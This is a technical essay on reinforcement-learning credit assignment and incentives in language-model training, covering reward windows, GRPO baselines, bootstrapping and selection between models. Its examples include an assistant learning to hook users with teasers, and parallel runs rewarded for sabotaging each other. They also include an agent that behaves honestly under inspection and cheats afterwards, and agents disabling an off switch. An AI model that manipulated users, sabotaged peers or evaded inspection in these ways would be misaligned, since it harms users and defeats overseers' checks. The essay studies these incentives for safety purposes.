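When there are several decisions, an observation may be valuable only because a later decision will use it. The simplest case in the 2024 paper by Carey and colleagues amounts to writing oneself a note. Suppose the assistant learns which of two equally likely answers the user will want, and writes a note. When it later replies, it sees only the note. The reward is 1 if the reply is the answer the user wants and 0 otherwise.

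If the reward for the reply counts towards both decisions, the assistant records the right answer and earns 1. Without the observation, it can only guess and averages 0.5. The observation therefore raises the expected reward for the first decision by 0.5, although the note affects the reward only through the reply.

If the reward for the reply is outside the note's window, every note is equally good, including a blank one. If writing a note also lowers the immediate reward by 0.01, the assistant writes nothing and its reply is right half the time. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) uses the term signalling for a player acting to pass on information that is valuable to another player. Here the assistant would be passing information to itself, but the short window gives it no reason to do so. A window meant to stop an assistant from steering users can also stop it from keeping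 useful records, unless the overseer rewards those records when the assistant makes them.

### Solubility

Finding out which observations can matter is easier if one can optimise the decisions one at a time. Solubility is the condition that makes this possible. Van Merwijk and colleagues define it using the same kind of extra parent as Koller and Milch's test for reliance, written $\Pi_j$ for decision $D_j$. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be put in an order such that, for every i,

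$$\Pi_{<i} \perp U(D_i) \mid \{D_i\}\cup \mathrm{Obs}(D_i)$$

Here $\Pi_{<i}$ contains the extra parents of all decisions before $D_i$ in the order, and $U(D_i)$ contains the utility nodes downstream of $D_i$. The condition means that no decision strategically relies on an earlier one. One can therefore find the best rule for the last decision first and work backwards.

Perfect recall guarantees solubility, but a diagram can be soluble even if the agent forgets things. In the two-reply example, the assistant sees neither T nor D1 when it writes the second reply, but the diagram is still soluble under full windows because the second reply doesn't rely on the first. The note example is insoluble when the reward for the reply counts towards both decisions, because the best reply depends on how the assistant writes its notes and the best note depends on how it will read them.

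With scored windows, the natural version of the condition replaces $U(D_i)$ with the utilities in $W(D_i)$. Shrinking a window can only make this condition easier to meet, because it leaves fewer utilities to separate. In the note example, the first decision can be solved without considering the second under a one-step window, but only because the first decision no longer carries an incentive to help the second.

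### A complete criterion for soluble diagrams

To identify which observations of chance nodes can have value in a soluble diagram, one can find an information link from a useless observation, delete it, and repeat until no such link remains. The order of deletion makes no difference. Earlier researchers had proved that the deleted links are worthless. In 2022, van Merwijk and colleagues proved that every observation whose link survives has positive value of information in at least one model with the original graph.

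Repetition is necessary because deleting one link can make another useless. Suppose the assistant sees the colour theme of the user's app before both replies, and the colour affects nothing else. Under full windows, the colour is useless for D2, which already has S, but it at first seems useful for D1 because it might influence D2 and therefore U2. Deleting the link from the colour to D2 removes the last open path from D1's point of view, so the link from the colour to D1 can then be deleted too. Under one-step windows, the colour is useless for D1 from the start, since D2 cannot affect U1.

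The proof has to construct a model in which a surviving observation is actually valuable, even though later decisions might make up for its absence. In one of the paper's examples, a coin toss X is 1 or 2, and an agent makes two decisions:

1. The first decision chooses which of two random bits the agent will see before the second.
2. The second decision, which also has access to X, names one of the two positions and states which bit is there.

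The agent earns a point if the stated bit is correct and another if the position it names equals X. If the first decision can use X, it reveals the bit at position X, and the agent earns 2. Otherwise it reveals the wrong bit half the time. When that happens, the best second decision is to name position X and guess the bit, which earns 1.5 on average. The agent therefore averages 1.75 when the first decision can't use X, so X is worth 0.25 to that decision. That value comes entirely from what the second decision does with the revealed bit. If the points were outside the first decision's window, X would be useless to it.

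The theorem doesn't cover remembered decisions. In the graph with arrows D → D′, D → U and D′ → U, the agent makes both decisions and has no other observations. The test keeps the link D → D′, but remembering D has no value because the agent can choose the best pair of decisions in advance.

### Insoluble diagrams

The note example shows that remembering a decision can be valuable when the decision carries information. The note depends on a random fact, so the agent cannot know its contents in advance. The 2022 theorem does not cover this example, both because the diagram is insoluble and because the remembered variable is a decision.

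For insoluble diagrams, Lee and Bareinboim published a criterion in 2020 that can show some observations and remembered decisions to be worthless. It has several requirements, and it was unclear whether all of them were necessary. In their 2024 paper, Carey and colleagues prove that one of them is, for a wide class of graphs. Their theorem says that every observation in a graph can be valuable, each in some model, if three conditions hold throughout:

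- Every decision has a directed path to the outcome.
- Every observation is d-connected to the outcome, given its decision and that decision's other observations.
- For every observation, the choice of its decision's rule remains d-connected to the outcome even given all the other decisions and observations, along with any decisions that these determine.

The third condition excludes remembered decisions that the agent could have made in advance. It implies that every remembered decision has at least one observation of its own that is not another decision.

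Without solubility, the proof must also deal with the possibility that an earlier decision sees the same facts as the observation under study and passes on the answer, making the observation unnecessary. Carey and colleagues prevent this by giving the hidden variable more bits than the earlier decision can transmit. It isn't known whether Lee and Bareinboim's other requirements are necessary, so their criterion may miss some observations that the graph alone shows to be worthless.

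### Different windows for different decisions

Most of these results assume that all decisions serve the same total.

| Result | Diagrams covered | Rewards that count | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | One decision | One sum | Exactly which observations can be valuable |
| Van Merwijk and colleagues | Several decisions, soluble | One shared sum | Exactly which chance-node observations can be valuable |
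| Carey and colleagues (2024) | Several decisions, including insoluble cases | One shared outcome | Conditions under which every observation can be valuable |

When decisions are scored on different windows of rewards, we need a result about games. *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) provides part of it. Milch and Koller call an observation ignorable at a decision D if, whatever the diagram's parameters and whatever rules the other decisions follow, some optimal rule at D ignores it. They state that this holds if and only if the observation is d-separated from that player's own utilities downstream of D, given D and the other observations. If each decision has its own player, those utilities are the rewards in that decision's window, so the test for useless observations still works when every decision has a different window.

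The test can keep information links that are useless in equilibrium, because it allows the other decisions to follow any rules, including bad ones. In Milch and Koller's example, a robot wants to eat at the same restaurant as a film star, who wants to avoid it. Both can see which restaurant has the prettier sign, though neither cares. Each could gain by looking at the sign if the other's choice depended on it, so the test keeps both links. But in the only equilibrium, both choose at random and the sign doesn't help either of them. Milch and Koller's second procedure avoids this by starting with no information links and adding back only those that would be useful. Any equilibrium of the reduced diagram is also an equilibrium of the original, but the reduction can lose equilibria in which players coordinate on irrelevant information. In some games, all players prefer the lost equilibrium.

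The meaning of "value of information" changes when decisions have different reward windows. An extra observation can lower the best achievable total when the windows overlap, but not when all decisions share one sum, because then the agent could ignore the observation. In the earlier example where a hooked user's third rating after a second teaser is 2.0, the first reply avoids hooking anyone, so the rewards in the second reply's window, {U2, U3}, total 2.0.

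Suppose the assistant sees nothing before writing the second reply, so it must give every user the same one. In equilibrium, the second reply is always plain, so the assistant sends susceptible users a teaser first. Half of all users become hooked, and a plain second reply averages 2.25 in its window, compared with 2.15 for a teaser. Seeing the user's state therefore lowers the second reply's score from 2.25 to 2.0, because it changes the first reply. This can't happen under one-step windows, because the choice of first reply doesn't depend on the second.

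Solubility does not carry over directly either. Hammond and colleagues call the corresponding condition for games sufficient recall. This condition rules out circular reliance only among a single player's decisions, so a diagram with one player per decision can meet it even if different players' decisions rely on one another in a circle.

No published criterion appears to identify exactly which observations can be valuable in equilibrium when each decision has a different reward window. Van Merwijk and colleagues leave the generalisation to multi-agent diagrams for future work, and Carey does the same for the analysis of incentives.

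## Reading the scored rewards off a training update

Whoever draws a causal influence diagram can give its decisions any scored windows they like. In a real system, the windows depend on the update rule, the formula by which training changes the model's parameters after observing actions and rewards. Language models commonly learn from rewards through some version of the policy-gradient rule, and one can read each decision's window directly from it. (Next-token training and selection between finished models also shape behaviour, but this formula doesn't cover them.)

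### A sum over decisions

Let $\pi_\theta(d\mid o)$ be the probability that a model with parameters θ takes action d after observing o. After one conversation, the basic policy-gradient rule moves the parameters in the direction

$$g=\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(D_t\mid O_t)$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The return, $G_t$, is a number computed from the rewards. Training raises the probability of actions with higher returns by more, so over many conversations they displace actions with lower returns.

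To find out which rewards a decision D is optimised for, take a single reward U that appears in its return. Since $\pi\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, the average contribution of U is

$$E\big[\,U\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(D\mid O)\,\big]=E_O\Big[\sum_d \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(d\mid O)\;E[\,U\mid O,d\,]\Big]$$

On the right, the derivative applies only to the rule at D. The frequency of each observation depends on earlier rules, and the expected value of U depends on later ones, but the formula treats both as fixed. This term therefore moves the rule at D towards actions with a higher expected U, given the current rules at all other decisions. Adding up the terms for every reward in the return gives the scored window W(D), which is the set of rewards in the number that multiplies D's log-probability.

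Rewards that D can't affect contribute nothing to the average update. If the expected value of U is the same for every action, it factors out of the sum over actions, leaving the gradient of the total probability. That gradient is zero because the total probability is always 1. Multiplying the second reply's log-probability by U1 + U2 therefore has the same average effect as multiplying it by U2 alone.

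For the two-reply example, let p be the probability that a susceptible user gets a teaser first, and let a parameter of its own control p through a logistic curve. The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − p for a teaser and −p for a plain reply, so the average update is

$$p(1-p)\,\big(G_{\text{teaser}}-G_{\text{plain}}\big)$$

If the return includes only U1, this is −0.2p(1 − p), so teasers become rarer. If the return includes both ratings and the second reply is plain, it is +0.3p(1 − p), so teasers become more common.

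### Three returns and their windows

| Return for each reply | W(D1) | W(D2) | Best first reply to a susceptible user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards from that reply onwards | {U1, U2} | {U2} | Teaser (2.3 against 2.0) |
| That reply's own reward | {U1} | {U2} | Plain (1.0 against 0.8) |
| One final reward R, for both replies | {R} | {R} | Depends on what R measures |

If R is the sum of the two ratings, the third row has the same effect as the first. If R is only the last rating, the first reply is still a teaser, because a teaser scores 1.5 and the alternative scores 1.0.

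A language model writes a reply as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token is a decision. The log-probability of the reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so multiplying every token's term by the same reward gives the same update as treating the reply as one decision. It also puts that reward in the window of every token, including the first. With a one-step window, where each reply is scored only on its own reward, training can shape an opening sentence for its effect on the closing one, but not for its effect on the next reply.

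### What multi-turn training of language models does

Language models that act as agents usually take many turns, such as searches or edits to a program, before anyone scores the result. According to *How Much, Then Where* (2026), the training signal is almost always a single outcome at the end. In the typical set-up that *Self-Credit* (2026) describes, the final answer earns 1 or 0. Training compares this score with those of other attempts at the same task, and the resulting number weights every token the model wrote in every turn.

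Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, runs the model several times on each task. It calculates each run's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the run's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update uses this advantage in place of the return. Since the advantage depends on the final reward, that reward is in the window of every turn, however early. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that many multi-turn methods use rewards for the whole run. Full windows are therefore the right starting assumption for agents trained this way.

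Many papers from 2026 criticise this arrangement, but mostly not because the window is long. *TRACE* (2026) objects that a single advantage for the whole run can't separate useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones. *RTPO* (2026) adds that the advantage mixes a turn's own contribution with the effects of earlier turns and with later chance events. A common remedy is to estimate how much each turn changed the expected outcome:

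$$A_t = Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$$

Here V is the expected return from the current state, and Q is the expected return after taking a particular action there. V doesn't depend on the action, so it contributes nothing to the update on average. Q still includes the final reward. With accurate estimates, the update covers the same window of rewards as before, and only the noise changes.

Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, measure this difference in noise. They call a turn routine if none of the actions the model might take there would change the distribution of the final reward. For example, a coding agent that has decided to look at a test failure can run the whole test suite or only the failing test. Routine turns contribute nothing on average under either method. Perfect turn-level estimates make their contribution exactly zero every time, whereas a single advantage for the whole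 run adds random pushes that cancel only over many runs. If ρ is the share of turns that matter, the gain in signal-to-noise ratio from turn-level estimates is proportional to $\rho^{-1/2}$ under the paper's assumptions, so making those turns a hundred times rarer makes the gain ten times larger. In an artificial environment that met these assumptions, this law explained 99.9% of the variation. Noise can determine whether training ever finds a distant reward, but not whether that reward counts.

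Adding rewards for individual turns can change the window but does not necessarily shorten it. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes MT-GRPO, in which an early turn gets credit for its own result, such as the quality of a search, and for part of the final outcome, so its window contains both rewards. *VETTA* (2026) estimates values separately for whole turns and for the tokens within them, and the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes Turn-PPO, which treats each complete response as one action. Neither choice of unit determines how far ahead the return counts rewards.

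Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) compared windows directly in *Kevin*. They trained a language model to write programs for graphics processors and improve them over several turns, scoring each turn for correctness and speed. They first gave each turn only its own score, a one-step window, but this failed to reward early, mediocre programs that led to fast ones later. They also tried giving every turn the best score from the whole run, which ignored what each turn had contributed. They settled on a sum of the current and later scores, with a weight of 0.4 on the next turn's score, 0.16 on the one after that, and so on.

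The best-score version also shows why the rule about earlier rewards requires a sum. When training uses the maximum score, a reward that has already arrived can change what the next decision is optimised for. In the two-reply example, a neutral user has already given the first reply 1.0. A plain second reply earns another 1.0 and a teaser earns 0.6, but the best score is 1.0 in both cases, so training does not favour the plain reply.

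### What a stop-gradient blocks

In a policy gradient, a later reward usually stays in the window even if a stop-gradient makes training treat it as a constant.

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) gives a general formula for taking derivatives when a calculation includes random choices. It uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed:

$$L=\sum_w \hat Q_w \log p(w\mid \text{inputs of } w)+\sum_c c$$

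The first sum covers every sampled value w that the parameters influence, such as a token. $\hat Q_w$ is the total of all the costs that w affects, so it is a full window. The second sum covers the costs and matters when the parameters affect a cost through differentiable arithmetic.

*DiCE* (2018) explains that the formula treats the costs in $\hat Q_w$ as fixed samples, which removes their direct dependence on the parameters. The basic policy gradient therefore already has a stop-gradient on its rewards. Later rewards still affect the gradient because they multiply the log-probability of the earlier action. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) describes this as the parameters' influence along the non-differentiable path through sampled values.

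In the two-reply example, the assistant's reply is sampled text and the user is a person, so no derivative can pass through the user's state, and a stop-gradient on S or U2 would change nothing. Shortening the first reply's window requires removing U2 from the number that multiplies that reply's log-probability.

A stop-gradient does make a difference when the code contains a differentiable route from the first reply to the second rating. For instance, the user might be simulated by a neural network that receives the reply as a list of continuous numbers. A stop-gradient on the simulated state would then block the routes D1 → S → U2 and D1 → S → D2 → U2 but leave D2 → U2 open. The earlier policy-level score, which held the user's state fixed while both replies changed, requires this kind of block.

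### Value estimates at a cut-off

An episode can end before the window does. Imagine that training stops each conversation after the first reply, so that only U1 arrives. If the return is U1 alone, the window is {U1}. But many algorithms add an estimate of the reward that would have followed from the last state:

$$G_1=U_1+\hat V(S)$$

This practice is called bootstrapping. If other episodes start at the second exchange, the algorithm can learn from them that a hooked user is worth 1.5, a neutral one 1.0 and an irritated one 0.9. For a susceptible user, a teaser then scores 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3 and a plain reply 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. The assistant sends the teaser, as it would under full windows, even though no training episode contains both replies. In the graph, $\hat V$ is a utility node, and the path D1 → S → $\hat V$ makes a control incentive on S possible again.

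Adding the estimate is correct for some tasks. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish time limits that are part of the task from those that only break up training. When a limit only breaks up training, they recommend adding the value of the last state, because the agent is supposed to keep going after training. Nothing after the limit should count if the limit is part of the task.

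Their grid world has one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move costs 1 point and each episode lasts at most three steps. They trained three versions of a Q-learner:

| How the agent treats the time limit | What it learns to do |
|---|---|
| As the end of the task, and it knows how much time is left | Go to the nearest goal it can reach in time, otherwise stay put |
| As an interruption, and it adds the value of the last state | Go to the 50-point goal, however far away |
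| As the end of the task, but it doesn't know how much time is left | Go to the nearest goal, even if there is too little time |

The second agent plans for rewards beyond the end of its episodes. Pardo and colleagues found the same with a simulated one-legged robot. After training in episodes of a few hundred steps with the value estimate added, it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. A version that treated the time limit as the end, and knew the time left, learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance.

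The third agent shows that leaving out the estimate at the cut-off may not be enough. Mid-episode, the agent still uses the estimated value of the next square. It can't tell how much time remains, so when time is short it still uses values learned from episodes with time to spare. Pardo and colleagues note that methods that use only the rewards actually received don't have this problem. Showing that a window closes with the episode therefore requires checking every learned estimate in the return, including how training produced it.

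### Discounting as a graded window

A discount γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay. For the first reply, this has the same effect as the earlier weight on U2, so if the second reply is plain, a susceptible user gets a teaser as the first reply when γ exceeds 0.4. At 0.4, both options for the first reply score 1.4. Baronio and colleagues happened to choose a discount of 0.4 for their programs.

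The threshold depends on how long the effect lasts. If a hooked user gave an extra 0.5 points in every later exchange without end, the total discounted gain would be 0.5γ/(1 − γ), and the teaser would have the higher return whenever γ was above about 0.29. Unless γ is zero, every later reward stays in the window, so the graph admits the same control incentives as it would without discounting.

### An update that follows no single score

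Discounting also affects how the decisions fit together. If the aim is to maximise U1 + γU2, the exact gradient multiplies the second reply's term by γ, because its reward arrives one step later. In general, it multiplies the term for step t by an outer factor of $\gamma^t$. Common versions of the policy gradient leave this factor out:

$$\text{exact: } \sum_t \gamma^t\, Q_\gamma\,\nabla\log\pi \qquad\qquad \text{common: } \sum_t Q_\gamma\,\nabla\log\pi$$

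$Q_\gamma$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from step t onwards. In the common version, the two replies are optimised for different sums, because U2 is weighted by γ for the first reply and by 1 for the second.

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, asked whether the common version is the exact gradient of some other objective. They proved that in general it isn't the gradient of any function. In their example, the agent must choose the right action in a first state to reach a second one, where the right action earns 1 point. Separate parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ control the probabilities $\sigma(\theta_1)$ and $\sigma(\theta_2)$ of acting correctly. The two parts of the update are

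$$F_1=\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2)\qquad F_2=\sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$$

If $F_1$ and $F_2$ were the slopes of one smooth function, the rate at which $F_2$ changes with $\theta_1$ would equal the rate at which $F_1$ changes with $\theta_2$. The rates differ by $(1-\gamma)\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$, which is positive for every γ below 1, so no function has these slopes, even in a small region.

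The same test works on the two-reply example with γ = 0, which is a one-step window. For susceptible users, let one parameter control how often the first reply is a teaser and another how often the second is plain. A plain second reply is worth 0.8 points more than a teaser to a hooked user but only 0.4 more to a neutral one, so the push on the second reply depends on the rule for the first. The push on the first reply is always towards plain, whatever the rule for the second, so the two rates of change again differ. In general, the whole update doesn't climb any single overall score, which is why one-step windows need an equilibrium between time steps.

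Nota and Thomas also show that training can lead towards the policy with the lowest possible reward, both in the first step and in total. In another example with γ = 0, one parameter sets the probability of the good action in every state. In the first state, the good action earns 1 and the bad one earns −1. In the second, the good action earns −2 immediately and leads to 100 later, while the bad one earns 2 immediately and leads to −100 later. The good action's immediate loss in the second state outweighs its immediate gain in the first, so training drives the model towards always taking the bad action. With separate parameters for the two states, the model would at least have learned the good action in the first.

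The theorem applies only to updates that sum over the steps of an episode, use data from the current policy and have exact values. Such an update need not be a gradient, but it can be one. In a one-step episode, for example, the missing factor changes nothing. The theorem does not cover updates that reuse old data or add other terms, or the surrogate objectives that methods such as PPO optimise on a fixed batch of data. An update can also improve an objective without being its gradient, and Nota and Thomas acknowledge that methods without the outer factor work well in practice. They mainly object to how researchers describe these methods. All eight popular algorithms they reviewed left the factor out, and only one of the eight papers pointed this out. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that the discounted objective rarely reflects what practitioners want,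 which may be why few people have minded the factor's absence.

### Baselines that an action can affect

Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline from the return to reduce noise. This leaves the average update unchanged as long as the action can't affect the baseline, by the same argument that shows why some rewards drop out. If the action can affect the baseline, the baseline becomes part of what the decision is optimised for, with a negative sign.

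GRPO's baseline is the average reward of a group of runs. Pernot and Retault's proof that routine turns cancel out assumes that these runs are independent. The following derivation shows what can happen when they aren't. It comes from the formula, not from an experiment, and leaves out the division by the standard deviation. With four runs, the first run's advantage is

$$A_1=r_1-\tfrac14(r_1+r_2+r_3+r_4)=\tfrac34 r_1-\tfrac14(r_2+r_3+r_4)$$

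Suppose the runs share an environment, such as a file system, and the first run can lower each of the other three rewards by 0.4. The group average falls by 3 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.3, so the first run's advantage rises by 0.3 although its own reward hasn't changed. Its own reward has a weight of three quarters in its advantage, so sabotaging the others would still raise its advantage if doing so lowered its own reward by less than 0.4. If all four runs sabotaged each other, each run's reward would fall by 1.2. The update would still reward sabotage, because if one run stopped, its advantage would fall by 0.3.

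In the graph, the path runs from the first run's action through the other runs' rewards to the first run's advantage. A diagram of a single run doesn't contain this path. METR found that supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI had exchanged messages, which is a reason to test whether runs are independent rather than assume that they are.

A milder version can arise within one run. Baronio and colleagues' baseline averages over all turns of all runs of a task (16 runs of 4 turns in their final training), so the baseline for a first turn includes scores from later turns of the same run, which the first turn can affect. If training scored each turn only on its own result but kept this baseline, each later score in the run would still count towards the first turn, with a weight of −1/64.

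Pernot and Retault point out that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantage a nonlinear function of the reward, so two actions with the same average reward can have different average advantages. The window still contains the same reward, but training no longer simply maximises its average.

### Two diagrams of one Q-learner

Q-learning has no log-probability term, so we have to identify the rewards each decision is optimised for in another way. In Carey's Q-learner example, credited to Christiano, the diagram with the actual reward admits a control incentive on the next state, but the diagram with the learned estimate doesn't.

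Carey considers adding the estimate to the diagram as the decision of a second player who aims to predict the reward accurately. This doesn't change which variables meet the criterion for a control incentive. Carey also discusses using independent causal mechanisms to determine which parts of a system are decisions, but the answer still depends on which variables the modeller classes as mechanisms.

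The update rule helps to choose between the diagrams for a particular purpose. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate towards a target: the reward just received plus the highest estimate available in the next state. For a susceptible user and no discount, the targets for the first reply develop as follows, if all estimates start at zero:

| Stage of training | Target for a teaser | Target for a plain reply |
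|---|---|---|
| No estimates yet for the second reply | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 |
| Second-reply estimates are accurate | 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3 | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 |

At first the learner prefers the plain reply, as it would with a one-step window. Once the learner has learned the value of hooked users, U2 affects the first decision through the target. Programs that use neural networks usually put a stop-gradient on the target, but U2 still affects the decision because the target still includes the number 1.5.

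The diagram with the actual reward is therefore the better guide to what training will produce. The diagram with the estimate correctly describes a single choice by a system whose estimates no longer change, but its missing path does not show where those estimates came from. If the target had contained only U1, the estimates would have been 0.8 and 1.0, and the harmless reading would have been justified.

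### When something changes the agent's actions

Two algorithms that learn from the same rewards over the same period can still differ in which effects on those rewards they consider, much as a path-specific objective counts effects along some causal paths and ignores others. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen action may not be the one carried out, for example because a supervisor overrides it or the agent has damaged itself. An agent could respond by steering towards states where nobody interferes, or by changing its policy so that it doesn't trigger interference in its current state.

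Which interference an agent takes into account depends on its learning target. Q-learning computes its target as if the agent will carry out the best next action, so it learns the policy that would be optimal if nothing ever interfered. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of one next action. In "virtual Sarsa", this action is drawn from the agent's own policy, and the agent also ignores interference. In "empirical Sarsa", it is the action that actually occurred, and the agent takes into account future interference but not interference with its present action. Evolution strategies, which try out variations of a whole policy and favour those with more total reward, take both into account.

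Langlois and Everitt tested this with an agent that chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. In 10% of cases, it gets the one it didn't choose. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task, which costs 3 points. For each algorithm, the learned policy was the same in all 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from these numbers.

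| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies earned the most reward by producing a policy that behaves well under inspection and cheats afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can easily see the flaw.

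Ignoring interference is not always safer. In one grid world, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves would then be random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite.

A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing what the learner records as its action. If it records the move it intended while drunk, it treats the random stumbling as part of how the world responds, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. If it records the supervisor's replacement as its own action, it still ignores the switch. This works only where the interference depends only on the current state and what the policy would do there, so it would not cover a supervisor who checks how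 the policy behaves in a simulation.

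## Influences on training that the diagram leaves out

The update formula shows which rewards a reply is optimised for, but it omits some influences on training. Developers may choose between trained models, and a language model's early computation feeds into its later output. Either can let a reward outside a reply's scored window shape that reply. A model can also acquire goals that extend beyond every reward used in training.

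### Two meanings of "episode"

*Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit with a reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a chat with one user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training directly pressures the model to optimise. A consequence counts only if it happens before the gradients are computed and the gradients depend on it. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, though it may be much shorter.

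The unit that developers call an episode often matches the period over which training rewards an action's effects, because developers tend to pick units after which the environment resets. But calling a unit an episode doesn't prevent training from rewarding effects after it ends. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent can take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If the developer calls each day an episode, training may or may not teach the agent to give. Carlsmith advises checking the details of the training process and running experiments.

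Carlsmith is unsure whether policy gradients could teach the agent to give if it doesn't know whether it received a gift from the day before. On days when it did, it earns more than expected, and training reinforces whatever it happened to do. The basic policy gradient doesn't teach it to give, because today's action can't affect a gift that has already arrived. The gift adds noise to training but doesn't push the agent towards giving on average. Only the 1 point depends on today's action, so on average the agent learns to take it.

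Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode leaves out predicted consequences. A supervisor who foresaw every consequence could produce the same gradients as the actual outcome would, without waiting for it, but Carlsmith doesn't extend the term to that case. In the two-reply example, an overseer's accurate forecast of U2 brought the teasers back, although U2 was outside the window. Under Carlsmith's definition, the incentivized episode would still end before U2.

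### Selection between models

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether short-sighted learners stay short-sighted when a developer also selects between them. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it can't see. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1.0 |
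| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point at the next step. The agent learned by a policy gradient with a discount factor of zero, so each move was optimised only for its own immediate reward. Such an agent should defect, and it almost always did when Krueger and colleagues trained it without selection.

The next experiment added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The experiment ranked learners by their reward at the last step before copying. In large populations, the learners now often cooperated, although the reward table and the learners' own update rules had not changed.

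The two parts of the algorithm push in opposite directions. Let q be the probability that a learner cooperates. Cooperating costs 0.5 at the current step, so the gradient lowers q. But a learner that keeps the same q for a while earns an average of

$$q-0.5q-0.5=0.5q-0.5$$

per step, which rises with q. Selection therefore favours learners that were cooperating before the measured step. Krueger and colleagues found more cooperation with larger populations, which contain more unusual learners, and with shorter intervals between copying rounds.

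A longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation, because agents also cooperated when T was 1. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favours cooperation through the correlation between a learner's successive actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to have a higher reward. Two control experiments separated these explanations. The first replaced the copying with a second policy gradient that maximised the summed reward of the last T steps, and agents cooperated only when T was above 1. The second used Q-learning with a discount of zero and no selection, so only the correlation remained. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time.

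In the cooperative Q-learning runs, the estimated value of each move was about −0.07. Given the reward table, this implies that about 93% of cooperative moves followed cooperation, but only 43% of defections did. The learner averages the rewards for each move without knowing what came before, so it credits cooperating with rewards that came from having cooperated on the previous step. Defecting would have earned half a point more at every step. The agent learned to cooperate only from a favourable start, with a remembered bad experience of defecting and a first state that rewarded it as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. Once learned, cooperation persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps.

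The same selection effect appeared in a prediction task. The learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error, but it stops the other number from varying at the next step, which makes that number easy to predict. Ordinary gradient descent led to predictions of zero, while population-based training often led to predictions above 0.5 that made the other number predictable.

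Suppose the assistant's developer trains several versions with one-step windows and keeps the one with the best average rating over whole conversations. A version that sends everyone plain replies averages 2.0. If another version still sends teasers to susceptible users, perhaps because training hasn't finished, it averages 2.15 and the developer keeps it. This selection lets U2 influence the choice of first reply again, even though the return in the update hasn't changed. In a policy-level diagram, the selection score would be a utility node downstream of both replies.

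### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. The benefit of a cooperative move then goes to a competitor, the next learner to arrive at that copy. In the two-reply example, the version that uses teasers would lose 0.1 on its average first rating, and another version would collect the higher second rating from the hooked users.

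Swapping reduced undesirable behaviour to nearly the level without selection in both tests, except in a small population with frequent copying (10 learners, T = 1), where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. No Q-learning run with swapping learned to cooperate most of the time.

Swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to one type of user made that type more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With 20 recommenders and a selection round every 10 steps, population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests and the mix of users more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so the problem may not appear in weaker learners. Adding swapping to selection had no significant effect on the change in users.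 Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this setting because the groups of users drift apart, so the best recommendations differ between groups. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later found that moving recommenders between groups could even increase drift in the long run.

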